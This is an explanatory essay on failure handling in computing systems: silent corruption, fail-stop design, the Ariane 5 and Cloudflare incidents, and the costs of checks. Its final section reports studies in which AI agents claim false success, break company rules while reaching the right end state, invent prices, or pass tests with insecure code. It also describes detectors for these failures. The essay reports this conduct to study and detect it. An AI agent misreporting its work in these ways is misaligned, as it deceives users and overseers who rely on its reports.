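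Crashes can also mislead engineers about their cause. Bronson's *Core dump epidemiology* describes crashes in an OpenAI search service whose programs were jumping to invalid addresses. The engineers at first ruled out hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. They then used a script to analyse every crash record from the previous year and found two unrelated causes, an 18-year-old bug in a widely used library and a single machine whose processor miscalculated. The crashes from the faulty machine all came from one region and began on a clear date. In one of them, the program had continued through several more function calls with a wrong value before it stopped. Weeks of stress tests failed to reproduce the processor fault, but its crashes ended when OpenAI took the machine out of service.

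### Corruption in AI training

Training a large language model uses thousands of chips for weeks. Each step adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output, and the next step starts from the result, so one wrong number can affect every later step.

According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training to silent corruption, or one every nine days, and Google estimated one event every week or two for its Gemini models. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions in training Meta's Llama 3 to silent corruption. By Mitra and colleagues' figures, the median defective AI chip gave a wrong output about once in 1,090 hours, so a cluster of 10,000 chips with ten defective ones would produce a wrong output every four or five days. Meta's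 count includes only interruptions that somebody traced to silent corruption.

The effect of an error on the model varies widely. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) injected faults into the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation. Some faults were no worse than rounding noise, while others caused a brief jump in the training error, spread invalid numbers through the calculation or permanently changed the parameters. They also built a detector for suspicious updates. Repeating the latest step after an alarm largely removed the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

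*TrainSDC* (2026) evaluates another method, which checks parts of the calculation during training. It detected 71% of the faults in one small model and 63% in another, with 1,209 faults injected into each. The rates were 86% and 78% when a fault made 100,000 numbers wrong, but only 43% and 41% when it made ten wrong. The method raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps, so false alarms waste very little work. Missing small errors may be acceptable if most of them behave like noise, but a count of wrong numbers doesn't show how wrong each one is.

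How well both experiments' results apply to real machines depends on how closely the injected errors resemble real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* notes that earlier work used hypothetical error patterns or data from ordinary processors, so little is known about the patterns on the chips that train large models. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* compared machines known to be defective with healthy ones on the same task and found that errors occurred at irregular intervals and in a different pattern on each defective machine.

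### Discs that return the wrong data

A disc may report that it has saved data when it hasn't (a lost write), or save it in the wrong place. A checksum stored beside the data doesn't reveal a lost write, because the old data and the old checksum still match.

*An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram et al., 2008) covers 1.53 million discs in NetApp storage systems over 41 months. The systems compared data with checksums on every read, regularly read through everything in the background, and found more than 400,000 mismatches. In their first 17 months of use, 0.66% of the cheaper discs and 0.06% of the more expensive ones developed at least one mismatch. The systems found about 8% of the mismatches only while rebuilding the contents of a failed disc, when there may be no other copy left.

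These figures weaken Gray's calculation for pairs of discs. His example gives a 0.24% chance that the second disc fails during the 24-hour repair of the first. If the second disc was one of the cheaper kind and nobody had scanned it beforehand, the chance that it held a corrupted block would be up to 0.66%. Corruption would damage only one block instead of the whole disc, but it could be more likely than a disc failure, and without a checksum nobody would notice it.

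Testing cannot show that a large storage system is free of such errors. *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), on DSHR's Blog, gives the example of a system meant to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a century with a 50% chance that every bit survives. A test that confirmed this within one year would cost about a thousand times as much as the system.

### Neither working nor halted

Some components neither halt nor give wrong results, yet their users can't get their work done. Drawing on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud, Huang and colleagues (2017) used the term *gray failure* for cases in which applications have problems but the system's failure detector reports none. The detector doesn't measure the problem that affects the applications. For example, a server may answer every "are you alive?" message within a millisecond while requests that need its disc wait for minutes.

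In one incident, a storage server was nearly out of space, but a bug kept this information from reaching the manager program. The manager kept sending data to the server, which crashed, restarted and received more data. After several restarts, the detector declared the server broken and removed it. The remaining servers took on its load, so more of them ran out of space and went through the same cycle. The system would have lost only the first server if that server had halted cleanly at the start, and none if the manager had received an accurate report of its free space.

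Gray failure can also make spare parts harmful. Suppose a network spreads each large request across several switches. If one switch crashes, the others take over its traffic, but if it stays up and loses one message in a hundred, the network keeps using it and many requests are delayed. If each switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in this state, the chance that at least one is affected is about 0.4% with four switches and 1.6% with 16.

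*Fail-slow* hardware works correctly but much more slowly than it should. Gunawi and colleagues (2018) collected 101 reports of fail-slow incidents from 12 institutions that run large clusters. The reports covered discs, memory, processors and network equipment, and operators needed anything from hours to months to find the cause. In one incident, a network card that normally sent a gigabit per second dropped to about a kilobit and slowed a whole cluster of 100 machines. In the taxonomy these are timing failures, and timeouts detect them poorly. A disc that answers after 4.9 seconds never triggers a five-second limit, even if it normally takes ten milliseconds.

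Neither study gives a rate. Huang and colleagues analysed selected incidents, and Gunawi and colleagues relied on operators' reports, which probably favour memorable cases.

### Assumption coverage in practice

Assumption coverage, the share of failures that happen in the way designers assumed, is lower than many designs need. Mitra and colleagues estimate that 5,000 chips per million are defective and that about 1,000 of those can corrupt data. A design that assumes a defective chip can only stop therefore has coverage of at most about 80% for these defects.

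Most machines fail for other reasons, which raises the figure. Suppose a machine breaks down once in 20 years on average, stays in service for five years and takes a day to repair. Over those five years, 1,000 such machines have about 250 breakdowns, and about one of the machines has a processor that corrupts data, so about one failure in 250 is not silent. The chance of a breakdown on a given day is about 1 in 7,300. By the formula for fail-silent nodes, two machines that rely on silent failure are therefore safer than three voting machines only if fewer than one failure in 7,300 is not silent. At one in 250, the pair fails about 20 times as often as the three. The formula still understates the pair's risk, because it counts a corrupting processor as a single event, although the processor may produce wrong results for months.

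Coverage can also change while the hardware stays the same. After Google's library update, servers that had seemed healthy began to produce wrong results because the software had started to use their defective circuits. A coverage figure measured with one set of programs may not hold for another. It may also be too high, since it leaves out wrong results that nobody noticed.

Unlike programming mistakes, these defects are specific to one chip, so a second machine that repeats the calculation will almost always give a different result and expose the error. Mitra and colleagues consider duplicating every calculation too expensive for ordinary data centres, because it at least doubles the hardware and energy needed. They suggest checking only part of the time, since a defective chip keeps making errors and will eventually make one during a check. But Google checked 1% of the running time of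 thousands of training jobs, and at that rate it would take about 12 years to catch the median defective AI chip.

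## The argument for stopping, and where it breaks down

Databases that saved wrong balances and processors that miscalculated for months did damage because they kept running. This suggests that a component should stop as soon as it finds an error. Bruce Lindsay, who helped design IBM's database systems, made this case in *A Conversation with Bruce Lindsay* (Bourne, 2004). He recommended the medical rule of doing no harm and warned against "blundering forward" without knowing what has gone wrong. He said a component should either do its job or report why it didn't, and not "do something completely different".

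The argument has four premises:

1. A wrong result costs more than a missing one.
2. Undetected errors spread and become harder to undo.
3. Something independent can take over from a component that has stopped.
4. The check that triggers the stop is good enough, meaning that it finds most errors and seldom stops a healthy component.

Lindsay was thinking mainly of systems that store data permanently, such as databases, where all four premises usually hold. In other systems, any of them can be false, and stopping may then do more harm than the error.

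### A wrong result costs more than a missing one

This is clearly true of the bank. If its program stops, Anna has to send her €200 again later, but if it wrongly adds €2,000 to Ben's account, the bank has to get the money back from him. Stopping works for the bank because it has a *safe state*, a condition in which a system can remain for a while without serious harm. A fail-safe design puts a system into such a state when it fails. Railway engineers, for example, build signals that turn red when they lose power, so the trains wait.

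Which state is safe depends on what the component controls. For some machines a fail-silent controller is the better choice, and for others a fail-passive one, whose output freezes:

| What the component controls | Its output disappears | Its output freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Railway signal | The signal turns red and trains wait | The signal may stay green with a train on the track ahead |
| Crane hoist | The motor stops and a brake holds the load | The load may keep rising |
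| Ventilation fan in a mine | The fan stops and gas builds up | The fan continues at its last speed |
| Car brakes without a mechanical link | The car can't brake | The car can't change its braking force |

Neither column is acceptable for the brakes of a moving car. Such a system has to be fail-operational, so it needs spare components that can take over immediately, usually just until it reaches a safe state. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, and a car has to keep steering until it reaches the side of the road. If an automated car halts in the middle of a tunnel because its computer found an error, it has followed a fail-stop rule exactly, but the drivers behind it may crash into it.

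Some applications can also tolerate wrong results. Bourne cited Sabre, an airline reservation system whose operators accepted duplicate bookings at a rate of about one in 1,000 because somebody would eventually notice them. Lindsay added that a website can drop one request in 100 without much harm, because people reload the page, but that dropping every request for a few minutes would be reported in the New York Times. The harm done by a stop therefore depends partly on how many other things stop at the same time.

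Wrong results can still be harmful in these cases. A steering computer that turns the wheels the wrong way is worse than one that stops responding. Where both kinds of failure are dangerous, designers have to include spare components. Where a rough result is clearly better than none, the component should continue in a degraded mode and report that it is doing so. For example, a pacemaker that can no longer sense the heartbeat can pace the heart at a fixed rate.

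### Undetected errors spread and become harder to undo

If the bank's program adds too much to Ben's account, the error spreads to every later calculation that uses his balance. But many programs keep almost nothing from one task to the next, so an error in them may disappear. In *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (2004), Rinard, Cadar and colleagues tested whether such programs could ignore some of their errors.

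They studied *memory errors*. For example, if a program reserves space for 100 characters and then writes 120, the last 20 overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. Languages such as Java detect this and raise an exception, but C programs normally don't check. Attackers can exploit the missing check to insert their own instructions into a running program.

Rinard and colleagues built a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, which adds the missing checks to C programs. When a check finds an invalid write, the program discards the data. When it finds an invalid read, the program makes up a value. In both cases it then carries on. They compared this *failure-oblivious* version of five programs with an ordinary version and with one that stops at the first memory error:

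| Program | What triggers the error | Version that stops | Failure-oblivious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine, for reading email | A sender's name with many special characters | Exits at start-up until the user removes the sender's name with another program | Shortens the name in the message list but shows it in full in the message |
| Mutt, for reading email | A folder name that becomes too long in conversion | Exits before the user can do anything | Asks for a shortened name, learns that no such folder exists, and carries on |
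| Midnight Commander, a file manager | Links in certain archives, or a blank line in its settings file | Exits | Shows the links as broken and carries on |
| Sendmail, a mail server | Certain addresses, and every routine check for new mail | Can't be used at all | Delivered hundreds of thousands of messages correctly |
| Apache, a web server | Certain web addresses | Ends one worker process and starts another | Delivers the right page |

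Restarting didn't help Pine, because the message that triggered the error was still in the mailbox. Apache could restart its workers, but this took time. When the researchers flooded it with requests that triggered an error, the failure-oblivious version served ordinary visitors about 5.7 times as fast as the version that stopped at each error.

These results are impressive but limited. The team chose programs with known security holes and relied mostly on their own use of them to judge whether the results were acceptable. They ran the failure-oblivious Apache on their project's website for nine months, with about 400 outside requests a day, and received no complaints. Visitors might not have complained about slightly wrong pages, though.

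Rinard and colleagues attribute the success to *short error propagation distances*. A server reads a request, answers it and moves on to the next, so a wrong value usually disappears along with the request that produced it. They expected the method to work less well for numerical programs, where one error can affect much of the calculation. Training a language model is an extreme case of this kind of program.

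Continuing after an error also requires choosing what to continue with. Midnight Commander contains a loop that searches for the character "/" and never ends if the made-up values don't include one. The compiler therefore supplies all the small whole numbers in turn, with 0 and 1 more often because programs use them most. This ends the loop but doesn't establish which value would be right. *Exhaustive Exploration of the Failure-oblivious Computing Search Space* (2017) examined 16 real failures in which a program tried to use an object that didn't exist. It found 8,460 ways of continuing, each made up of one to eight changes to the program's normal course, and somebody has to decide which of them are acceptable.

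Rinard and colleagues also warn of a "bystander effect", in which developers make less effort to remove errors because they rely on a mechanism that compensates for them. They suggest banning the method during development, and their compiler can log each error.

The experiments still support a narrower form of the premise. The failure-oblivious version needs the same kind of check as the version that stops, and it discards the data that would have damaged nearby memory. The ordinary version, which had no checks, crashed in four of the five cases. In the fifth, Sendmail damaged its own memory in a way that apparently let attackers run their own code. But if the bank's program discarded the write of Ben's new balance, Anna's €200 would vanish and the books would stay wrong until somebody found the mistake. Carrying on is reasonable if a wrong value will disappear by itself, but not if the program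 saves it or acts on it.

### Something independent can take over

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket had lost all information about its orientation because two working units had switched themselves off.

These units, the inertial reference systems, measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active, while the other ran alongside it as a spare that the main computer could switch to. They had identical hardware and software. If any exception occurred, a unit had to report the failure, save a record of the circumstances and shut down its processor. This is very close to Gray's description of a fail-fast module.

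The failure developed in four steps:

1. Both units were still running software that aligns the sensors before launch. It had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. On the older Ariane 4, it kept running for a while so that the launch team could quickly restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds, instead of spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. The team had used this feature once, in 1989.
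2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a number related to this speed became too large for the format into which the software was converting it. The conversion raised an exception, and the spare unit shut down.
3. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.
4. The active unit sent diagnostic information to the main computer, which read it as flight data. The computer turned the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred. The rocket swung round, and the force of the air tore it apart.

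The developers identified seven variables that could cause such an exception and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, believing the values were physically limited or far below the maximum. That was true for Ariane 4. Nobody tested the units with Ariane 5's flight path, and the simulations of the whole flight used other software in their place. After the accident, simulations with the real flight path reproduced the failure.

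The spare ran the same software on the same flight, so it was bound to meet the same exception. Avižienis and colleagues call this a *common-mode failure*, in which one cause produces similar errors in several components. The Board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme that considered only random hardware faults. If a sensor breaks at random, shutting down its unit makes sense because the other unit is very unlikely to break at the same moment. For software, the Board instead recommended assuming that it is faulty until the best available methods show it to be correct.

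After lift-off, shutting down was also no longer safe, but the rule to shut down still applied. On the launch pad, a unit that shut down could be aligned again, which would delay the launch. In flight, it couldn't restart because it couldn't work out the rocket's orientation again.

One recommendation was that no sensor should ever stop sending its best estimate. This would probably have saved the flight, since the exception came from software whose results no longer mattered. The European Space Agency accepted the recommendation and planned, among other changes, to stop the units from shutting down their processors when they detect a fault (ESA, 1996). As a general rule, however, the recommendation is risky, because a unit with a broken gyroscope would keep sending wrong estimates, and without a warning the main computer might follow them instead of switching to the spare.

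The Board's suggestion to confine exceptions to individual tasks seems better. The alignment software could have stopped while the rest of the unit continued to measure the rocket's orientation. Lindsay described the same idea as the *scope* of an error. If one part of a database program fails without having touched shared data, the system can end that part and keep the rest running, but the whole system has to stop if the disc that holds the recovery log fails.

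The mistake on Ariane was a Bohrbug, and the spare received the same input. The failure therefore doesn't refute the premise for hardware, where spares hid almost every fault in Gray's data. It also doesn't show that identical spares never help with software, since a process pair can survive a Heisenbug.

### The detector is good enough

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and delivering pages. On 18 November 2025, visitors to many of these sites saw only an error page. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025) traced the outage to a check on the size of a file.

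Cloudflare scores each request to indicate whether it comes from a person or a bot, and website owners can use the score to block bots. The model that computes the score reads a file listing its *features*, the characteristics of a request that it uses. Cloudflare generates this file every five minutes and sends it to all its machines.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions in the database that the file is built from. The query that lists the features didn't specify which part of the database to read, so it began to return duplicates. The model used about 60 features, and the software reserved memory in advance for at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its *proxy*, the program that handles each request. The new version detected the problem but had no code to handle it, so it stopped processing the request and returned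 an error.

The old version didn't stop. It gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also turned away many real visitors, while customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. The same bad file made one program stop visibly and the other return wrong scores without signaling an error, and the wrong scores seem to have done less harm. At 13:05, engineers reduced the impact of the outage by moving two services to an earlier version of the proxy, which had the same problem with smaller effects. Many customers didn't need the score, so this comparison may not hold for other data. Prince also gives no figure for the visitors whom customers wrongly blocked.

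Stopping also didn't help the engineers find the cause quickly. An automated test raised an alarm at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors. But at first only part of the database had the new permissions, so a good file sometimes replaced a bad one and the network recovered for a few minutes. The team suspected an attack, especially since Cloudflare's status page, which runs elsewhere, happened to fail at the same time. The program's error message reported an unhandled error but didn't include the file or the limit, whereas Shore's example of a useful message includes both the missing setting and the file. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the errors began.

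The check correctly detected a faulty file. But the file was for scoring bots, and the reaction stopped requests that the proxy could otherwise have delivered. For a visitor with an ordinary request, the effect was the same as a false alarm. Every machine received the same file, so no healthy part of the network could take over, much as on Ariane.

Cloudflare could have chosen to fail open or to fail closed. A component that decides what may pass *fails open* if it lets everything through after a failure, and *fails closed* if it lets nothing through. Electricians use the terms the opposite way, because an open circuit blocks the current. The lock on an emergency exit should fail open during a power cut, and the lock on a bank vault should fail closed. Which one is fail-safe depends on whether it is worse to keep the right people out or to let the wrong ones in.

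Other Cloudflare services failed in more sensible ways that day. Access, which checks people's identity before they can use a company's internal applications, failed closed. Nobody whose login failed reached an application, but people who had already logged in could continue. The email filter lost one of its information sources and detected spam less accurately, but it kept delivering messages.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies two points where a different reaction would probably have spared customers the outage. The software that read the file could have fallen back on safe default values. When the bot module failed, the proxy could have given requests an acceptable score and let them through.

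A second outage on 5 December 2025 affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. Engineers had switched off an internal testing tool, and code in the old proxy then looked for a result that the tool hadn't produced. Cloudflare (2025) blamed "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic". It promised that its software would record such an error and either use a known good configuration or let traffic through without a score. Some services would probably let the customer choose between failing open and failing closed.

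Failing open is risky too, because an attacker who knows that a filter fails open has a reason to make it fail. The share of harmful requests may then rise just when nothing is checking them. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats the choice between failing open and failing closed as one of many trade-offs between security and reliability, which people make even when they don't realise it.

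By 2026, Cloudflare had adopted a third option, which it calls "fail stale". Its software keeps using the last good configuration and fails open or closed only if it doesn't have one. For bot detection, an old file is nearly as good as a new one. An old list of people with access to a building is more dangerous, because it may include someone fired an hour ago. Stale data should therefore carry a date and expire.

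Cloudflare kept its checks after the outages. Its new coding rules require services to confirm that the systems they depend on are in the expected state. The rules also forbid the command that had stopped the new proxy, except in tests and build scripts, so programmers now have to decide what happens after an error. Most configuration changes now reach a small share of traffic first, and the system reverses them automatically if errors appear, so a mistaken stop would affect far fewer people.

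### When a check is worth its false alarms

Whether to add a check that stops an operation depends on how often errors occur, how well the check finds them and what each outcome costs. Suppose the chance that an operation gives a wrong result is *q*, and the check catches a share *h* of these. It also stops a share *a* of the correct operations by mistake. A wrong result that gets through costs *D*, and each stop costs *S*. There are four possible cases:

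| Case | Probability | Cost without the check | Cost with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result, caught | *qh* | *D* | *S* |
| Wrong result, missed | *q*(1 − *h*) | *D* | *D* |
| Correct result, stopped by mistake | (1 − *q*)*a* | 0 | *S* |
| Correct result, not stopped | (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) | 0 | 0 |

The check changes the cost only in the cases where it stops the operation. On average, it therefore saves

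*qh*(*D* − *S*) − (1 − *q*)*aS*

per operation, before the cost of running the check itself.

Suppose a program reads invoices and pays them, and 2% of the amounts are wrong. A check catches 80% of these errors but also stops 5% of the correct payments. Each stop costs €10 because a clerk has to look at the invoice. If a wrong payment costs €1,000 on average, the check saves 0.016 × 990 − 0.049 × 10 = €15.35 per invoice. If the program only sorts invoices into folders, and a mistake costs €20, the same check saves 0.016 × 10 − 0.049 × 10 = −€0.33 per invoice, so the company would be better off without it.

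Out of 10,000 invoices, the check stops 160 wrong ones and 490 correct ones. About three-quarters of the stops are unnecessary, but the check is still very worthwhile for payments. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance that a stopped invoice is wrong (160/650, or about 25%) multiplied by *D* is greater than *S*, which here means that *D* must be more than about €41.

This threshold rises quickly as errors become rarer:

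| Wrong results per 10,000 invoices | Minimum *D*, with 5% false alarms | Minimum *D*, with 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | €41 | €13 |
| 20 | €322 | €41 |
| 2 | €3,134 | €322 |

As a program improves, a check that was once worthwhile may therefore cost more than it saves. When errors are rare, reducing false alarms also helps much more than catching the remaining errors. With two errors per 10,000 invoices and 5% false alarms, a check that caught every error would lower the threshold only from €3,134 to about €2,510.

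The four premises affect different parts of the formula. If *D* is no greater than *S*, even a perfect check saves nothing. If errors spread, *D* grows every day they go undetected. A spare that can take over keeps *S* low, and *h* and *a* measure the quality of the detector.

The formula can give the wrong answer if *S* leaves out rare but very expensive stops. Suppose one stop in 100 also halts the spare and blocks all payments for a day, which costs €100,000. The average cost of a stop is then 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100,000, or about €1,010. If a wrong payment still costs €1,000, the check would lose about €50 per invoice. Setting aside only the suspicious invoice and continuing with the others removes most of this risk without making the check less strict.

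Companies can measure *S* fairly easily, since people notice outages and clerks record the time they spend. The damage from missed errors is harder to see, so a company that counts only the costs it notices tends to weaken its checks too far. It can estimate how many errors it misses by having people examine a random sample of the invoices that passed. In the payment example, 9,350 of the 10,000 invoices pass and 40 of those are wrong, so a sample of 1,000 should contain about four errors.

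## AI agents that report success they did not achieve

As with the invoices that passed the check, users can sample the tasks an AI agent has reported as done and count how many aren't. They seldom do, because the agent's closing message is often all they see.

An agent can fail in four ways, depending on whether it halts before giving an answer and whether it warns the user. Suppose a user wants a flight to Lisbon and the booking doesn't go through:

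| | The user gets a warning | The user gets no warning |
|---|---|---|
| The agent halts | *Hand-over:* it passes the booking to a person and explains why | *Crash:* the run ends and no message arrives |
| The agent continues | *Honest failure:* it reports that it couldn't book and offers to try other dates | *False success:* it reports a booking that doesn't exist |

A hand-over is also honest, since the user learns that the task isn't done, and the figures below count it as an honest failure.

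An agent that crashes without a message fails like a fail-silent node. This does little harm if someone expects an answer by a certain time, and the harness can detect that the run has ended and send the missing warning. Of the 8,190 runs by older models listed in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), 3,120 stopped without reporting any status. A false report of success is harder to deal with because it gives nobody a reason to check.

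### Whether a task has failed at all

An agent's task is usually described in a sentence or two, which leaves a lot open. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest direct flight, and the agent books one for €58 that leaves at 5:40 a.m., before the first train to the airport. A flight at nine would have cost €61. The agent did what the user wrote, but many users would call this a failure. Someone therefore has to judge whether the task succeeded, and the agent may not know the answer when it reports "done".

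In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and a model that answers about mobile phones. Their definition of an error excludes such cases, because neither the question nor the reply shows what the user meant.

Researchers usually judge an agent's work with automated checks instead of the user's judgement, and these checks cover only part of what the user wants. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, had seven agent frameworks write or repair security-sensitive code. In 170 of 1,030 runs, about one in six, the code passed the available tests but was still insecure. In one task, a program built a command from a user's input and ran it, which lets an attacker add their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but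 the program still ran a command built from the input. The tests all passed because they used only harmless inputs. These failures also occurred in frameworks that used a second model as a reviewer. All the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so the rate may be lower for current agents.

An agent can also reach the right end state by breaking the rules on the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this *corrupt success*. They used tau-bench, a simulation in which a language model plays a customer and the agent looks up and changes records under a company's rules. The benchmark compares the final records with the expected ones. Cao and colleagues added six checks:

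- The agent's actions followed the company's rules.
- Its statements about those rules were true.
- It had done what it claimed to have done.
- The prices, dates and other data it gave matched the records.
- It respected the customer's wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

The share of successful runs fell sharply when a run had to pass all six as well:

| Agent | Retail, right end state | Retail, all checks passed too | Airline, right end state | Airline, all checks passed too |
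|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were therefore corrupt. In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi when only the end state was judged, but lower when the procedure also counted. The agents also broke the rules in different ways. After customers confirmed an action, GPT-5 repeatedly promised to carry it out and then never did, while Mistral often invented prices and flight details.

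GPT-5 checked the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline runs it had marked as corrupt and agreed with it on about 94%, but this doesn't show how many violations it missed. The checks are also strict, since one misstated fee counts as much as a forbidden refund. In the taxonomy, the service includes what the agent tells the customer as well as the records it leaves behind. An agent that invents a rule gives the customer wrong information, so most corrupt successes are content failures that the benchmark doesn't count.

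Some of the benchmark's verdicts were wrong too. Several tasks didn't allow for legitimate alternatives. In other runs, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to carry it out and passed by accident. Written rules don't cover everything an experienced employee knows not to do, and Cao and colleagues leave that unwritten knowledge outside their method.

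### How often agents claim false success

Counting false claims requires a way to judge whether the task succeeded without relying on what the agent wrote. Advani took such judgments from tau2-bench, which compares records like its predecessor, tau-bench. The corpus contains 9,876 published runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730.

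Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for certain phrases. Phrases such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set" count as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human" as an admission. A failed run is a false success if its message contains only claims, an honest failure if it contains only admissions, and ambiguous if it contains both or neither. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. They were spread very unevenly:

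| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

A person who read 200 of the failed runs without seeing the labels agreed with 183 of the labels. The method can still mislabel a run when the agent truthfully reports only part of a task. Suppose a customer asks the agent to change an address and return a lamp. The agent changes the address, doesn't return the lamp and writes "Your address has been updated". The message is true, but the run counts as a false success because the end state is wrong and the message contains "has been". Such cases are probably a minority, since the reader confirmed 92 of 100 runs labelled false successes.

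The table's percentages are shares of failures, but a customer wants to know how often a message reporting success is false. If every successful run also ended with such a message, about 177 of 1,581 success messages in the airline domain would be false, or one in nine. The rate would be about one in eight in retail and one in 240 in telecom.

In telecom, unlike the other domains, the simulated customer can also act and check the result, for example while troubleshooting a phone. The customer is therefore likely to contradict an agent that wrongly reports a working connection. This would fit the old principle that an independent component should check the result. Advani treats it only as a hypothesis, since it rests on one domain with 15 false successes, and telecom tasks differ from the others in other ways too. The agents also failed only about half as often there.

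The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with the two Claude models at 30 to 35%. Ranking models by this share can mislead. Suppose model X fails 20 of 100 tasks and reports 10 of those as done, while model Y fails 5 and reports 4 of those as done. Y misreports 80% of its failures and X only 50%. But X's claims of success are wrong in 10 of 90 cases and Y's in 4 of 99, so users can rely more on Y's reports.

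Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps for things such as shopping, music and payments. Here an agent ends a task by writing a status of "success" or "fail" into a database, so there are no phrases to interpret. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs, which never wrote "fail". Agents of the other two designs wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a status. Advani's tables imply that these agents reported success about 2,014 times in total, so about seven in ten of their success reports were false. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all much older than those in the tau2-bench corpus, and they failed far more often. The result shows that false success isn't limited to customer-service language, but it is weak evidence of how often current models do it.

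### Judges and simple detectors

A company that can't check every record might ask another language model to read each run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, each with five prompts, on a sample of 295 runs and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

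Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.640, when it read the run without the closing message. With the message, it scored 0.576. GPT-4o never scored above 0.545. Three of the judges also received the task's full specification, including the actions the benchmark expected, but Sonnet 4.5 still reached only 0.632. Advani attributes these results to judges treating confident language as evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges rated failed runs with confident closing messages as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete, on average, than runs that failed openly.

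Much simpler programs did better. One counts the words and pairs of words in a run and gives each a weight learned from labelled examples. On tasks that weren't in those examples, it scored 0.849, and a neural network with 184 million parameters scored 0.827.

A company could use such a detector to decide which runs a person should look at. By Advani's figures, one that flags 10% of runs finds 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags are right. These figures apply when about 7% of runs are false successes, the real share in this corpus. The best judge finds 13%, and 58% of its flags are right, but only in a sample where nearly half the runs are false successes. At a 7% share, the judge would find roughly 16%, and only about one flag in nine would be right. Out of 10,000 runs with 700 false successes, 1,000 flags would catch about 500 with the detector and 115 with the judge.

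The detector's advantage has limits too. It learned from labelled runs of the same benchmark, while the judges had no examples. When Advani trained the word-counting program on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the average score fell to about 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought it back to 0.83. The judges were also older models, and a current one might do better. The detector does not seem to have learned only the phrases that define the labels, because a version trained on everything except the closing message scored 0.924, almost the same as the 0.934 of one trained on the closing message alone.

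The AppWorld results add less than the headline figures suggest. The judges scored at most 0.537 and the best detector 0.953. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task, but their sample contained only failed runs, half of them false successes and half honest failures. The correct answer was always "no", so a perfect judge would have rated every run the same and scored 0.5. The detector learned to tell false successes from honest failures, which the status in the database already shows.

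Even on tau2-bench, half of the detector's flags at the 10% setting were false alarms. For high-stakes tasks, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the records. If the agent reports a refund, the harness can check the records for it.

### Errors that become plausible reports

In Advani's cases, agents reported actions that hadn't happened. An agent can also turn an error in its own system into a believable report about the world. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, calls this *fail-plausible* and considers it worse than gray failure because it misleads users as well as the failure detector.

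Wu runs a personal assistant that collects information, talks to its owner through messaging apps and carries out about 40 scheduled jobs. One of these jobs reads notes at night and sends its owner a digest. The worst failure developed like this:

1. A web page contained a malformed character, which cut short a request to the language model. The model's server replied with an error message.
2. The program logged the error, but through the same channel as its results. The error text ended up among the notes that the model was to summarise.
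3. The model looked for a common theme in these notes and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and there was no such crisis.
4. The system sent the analysis to the owner as part of the routine digest.

No component crashed and no test failed. The most important part of the repair was a single change that made the script send log messages through a separate channel.

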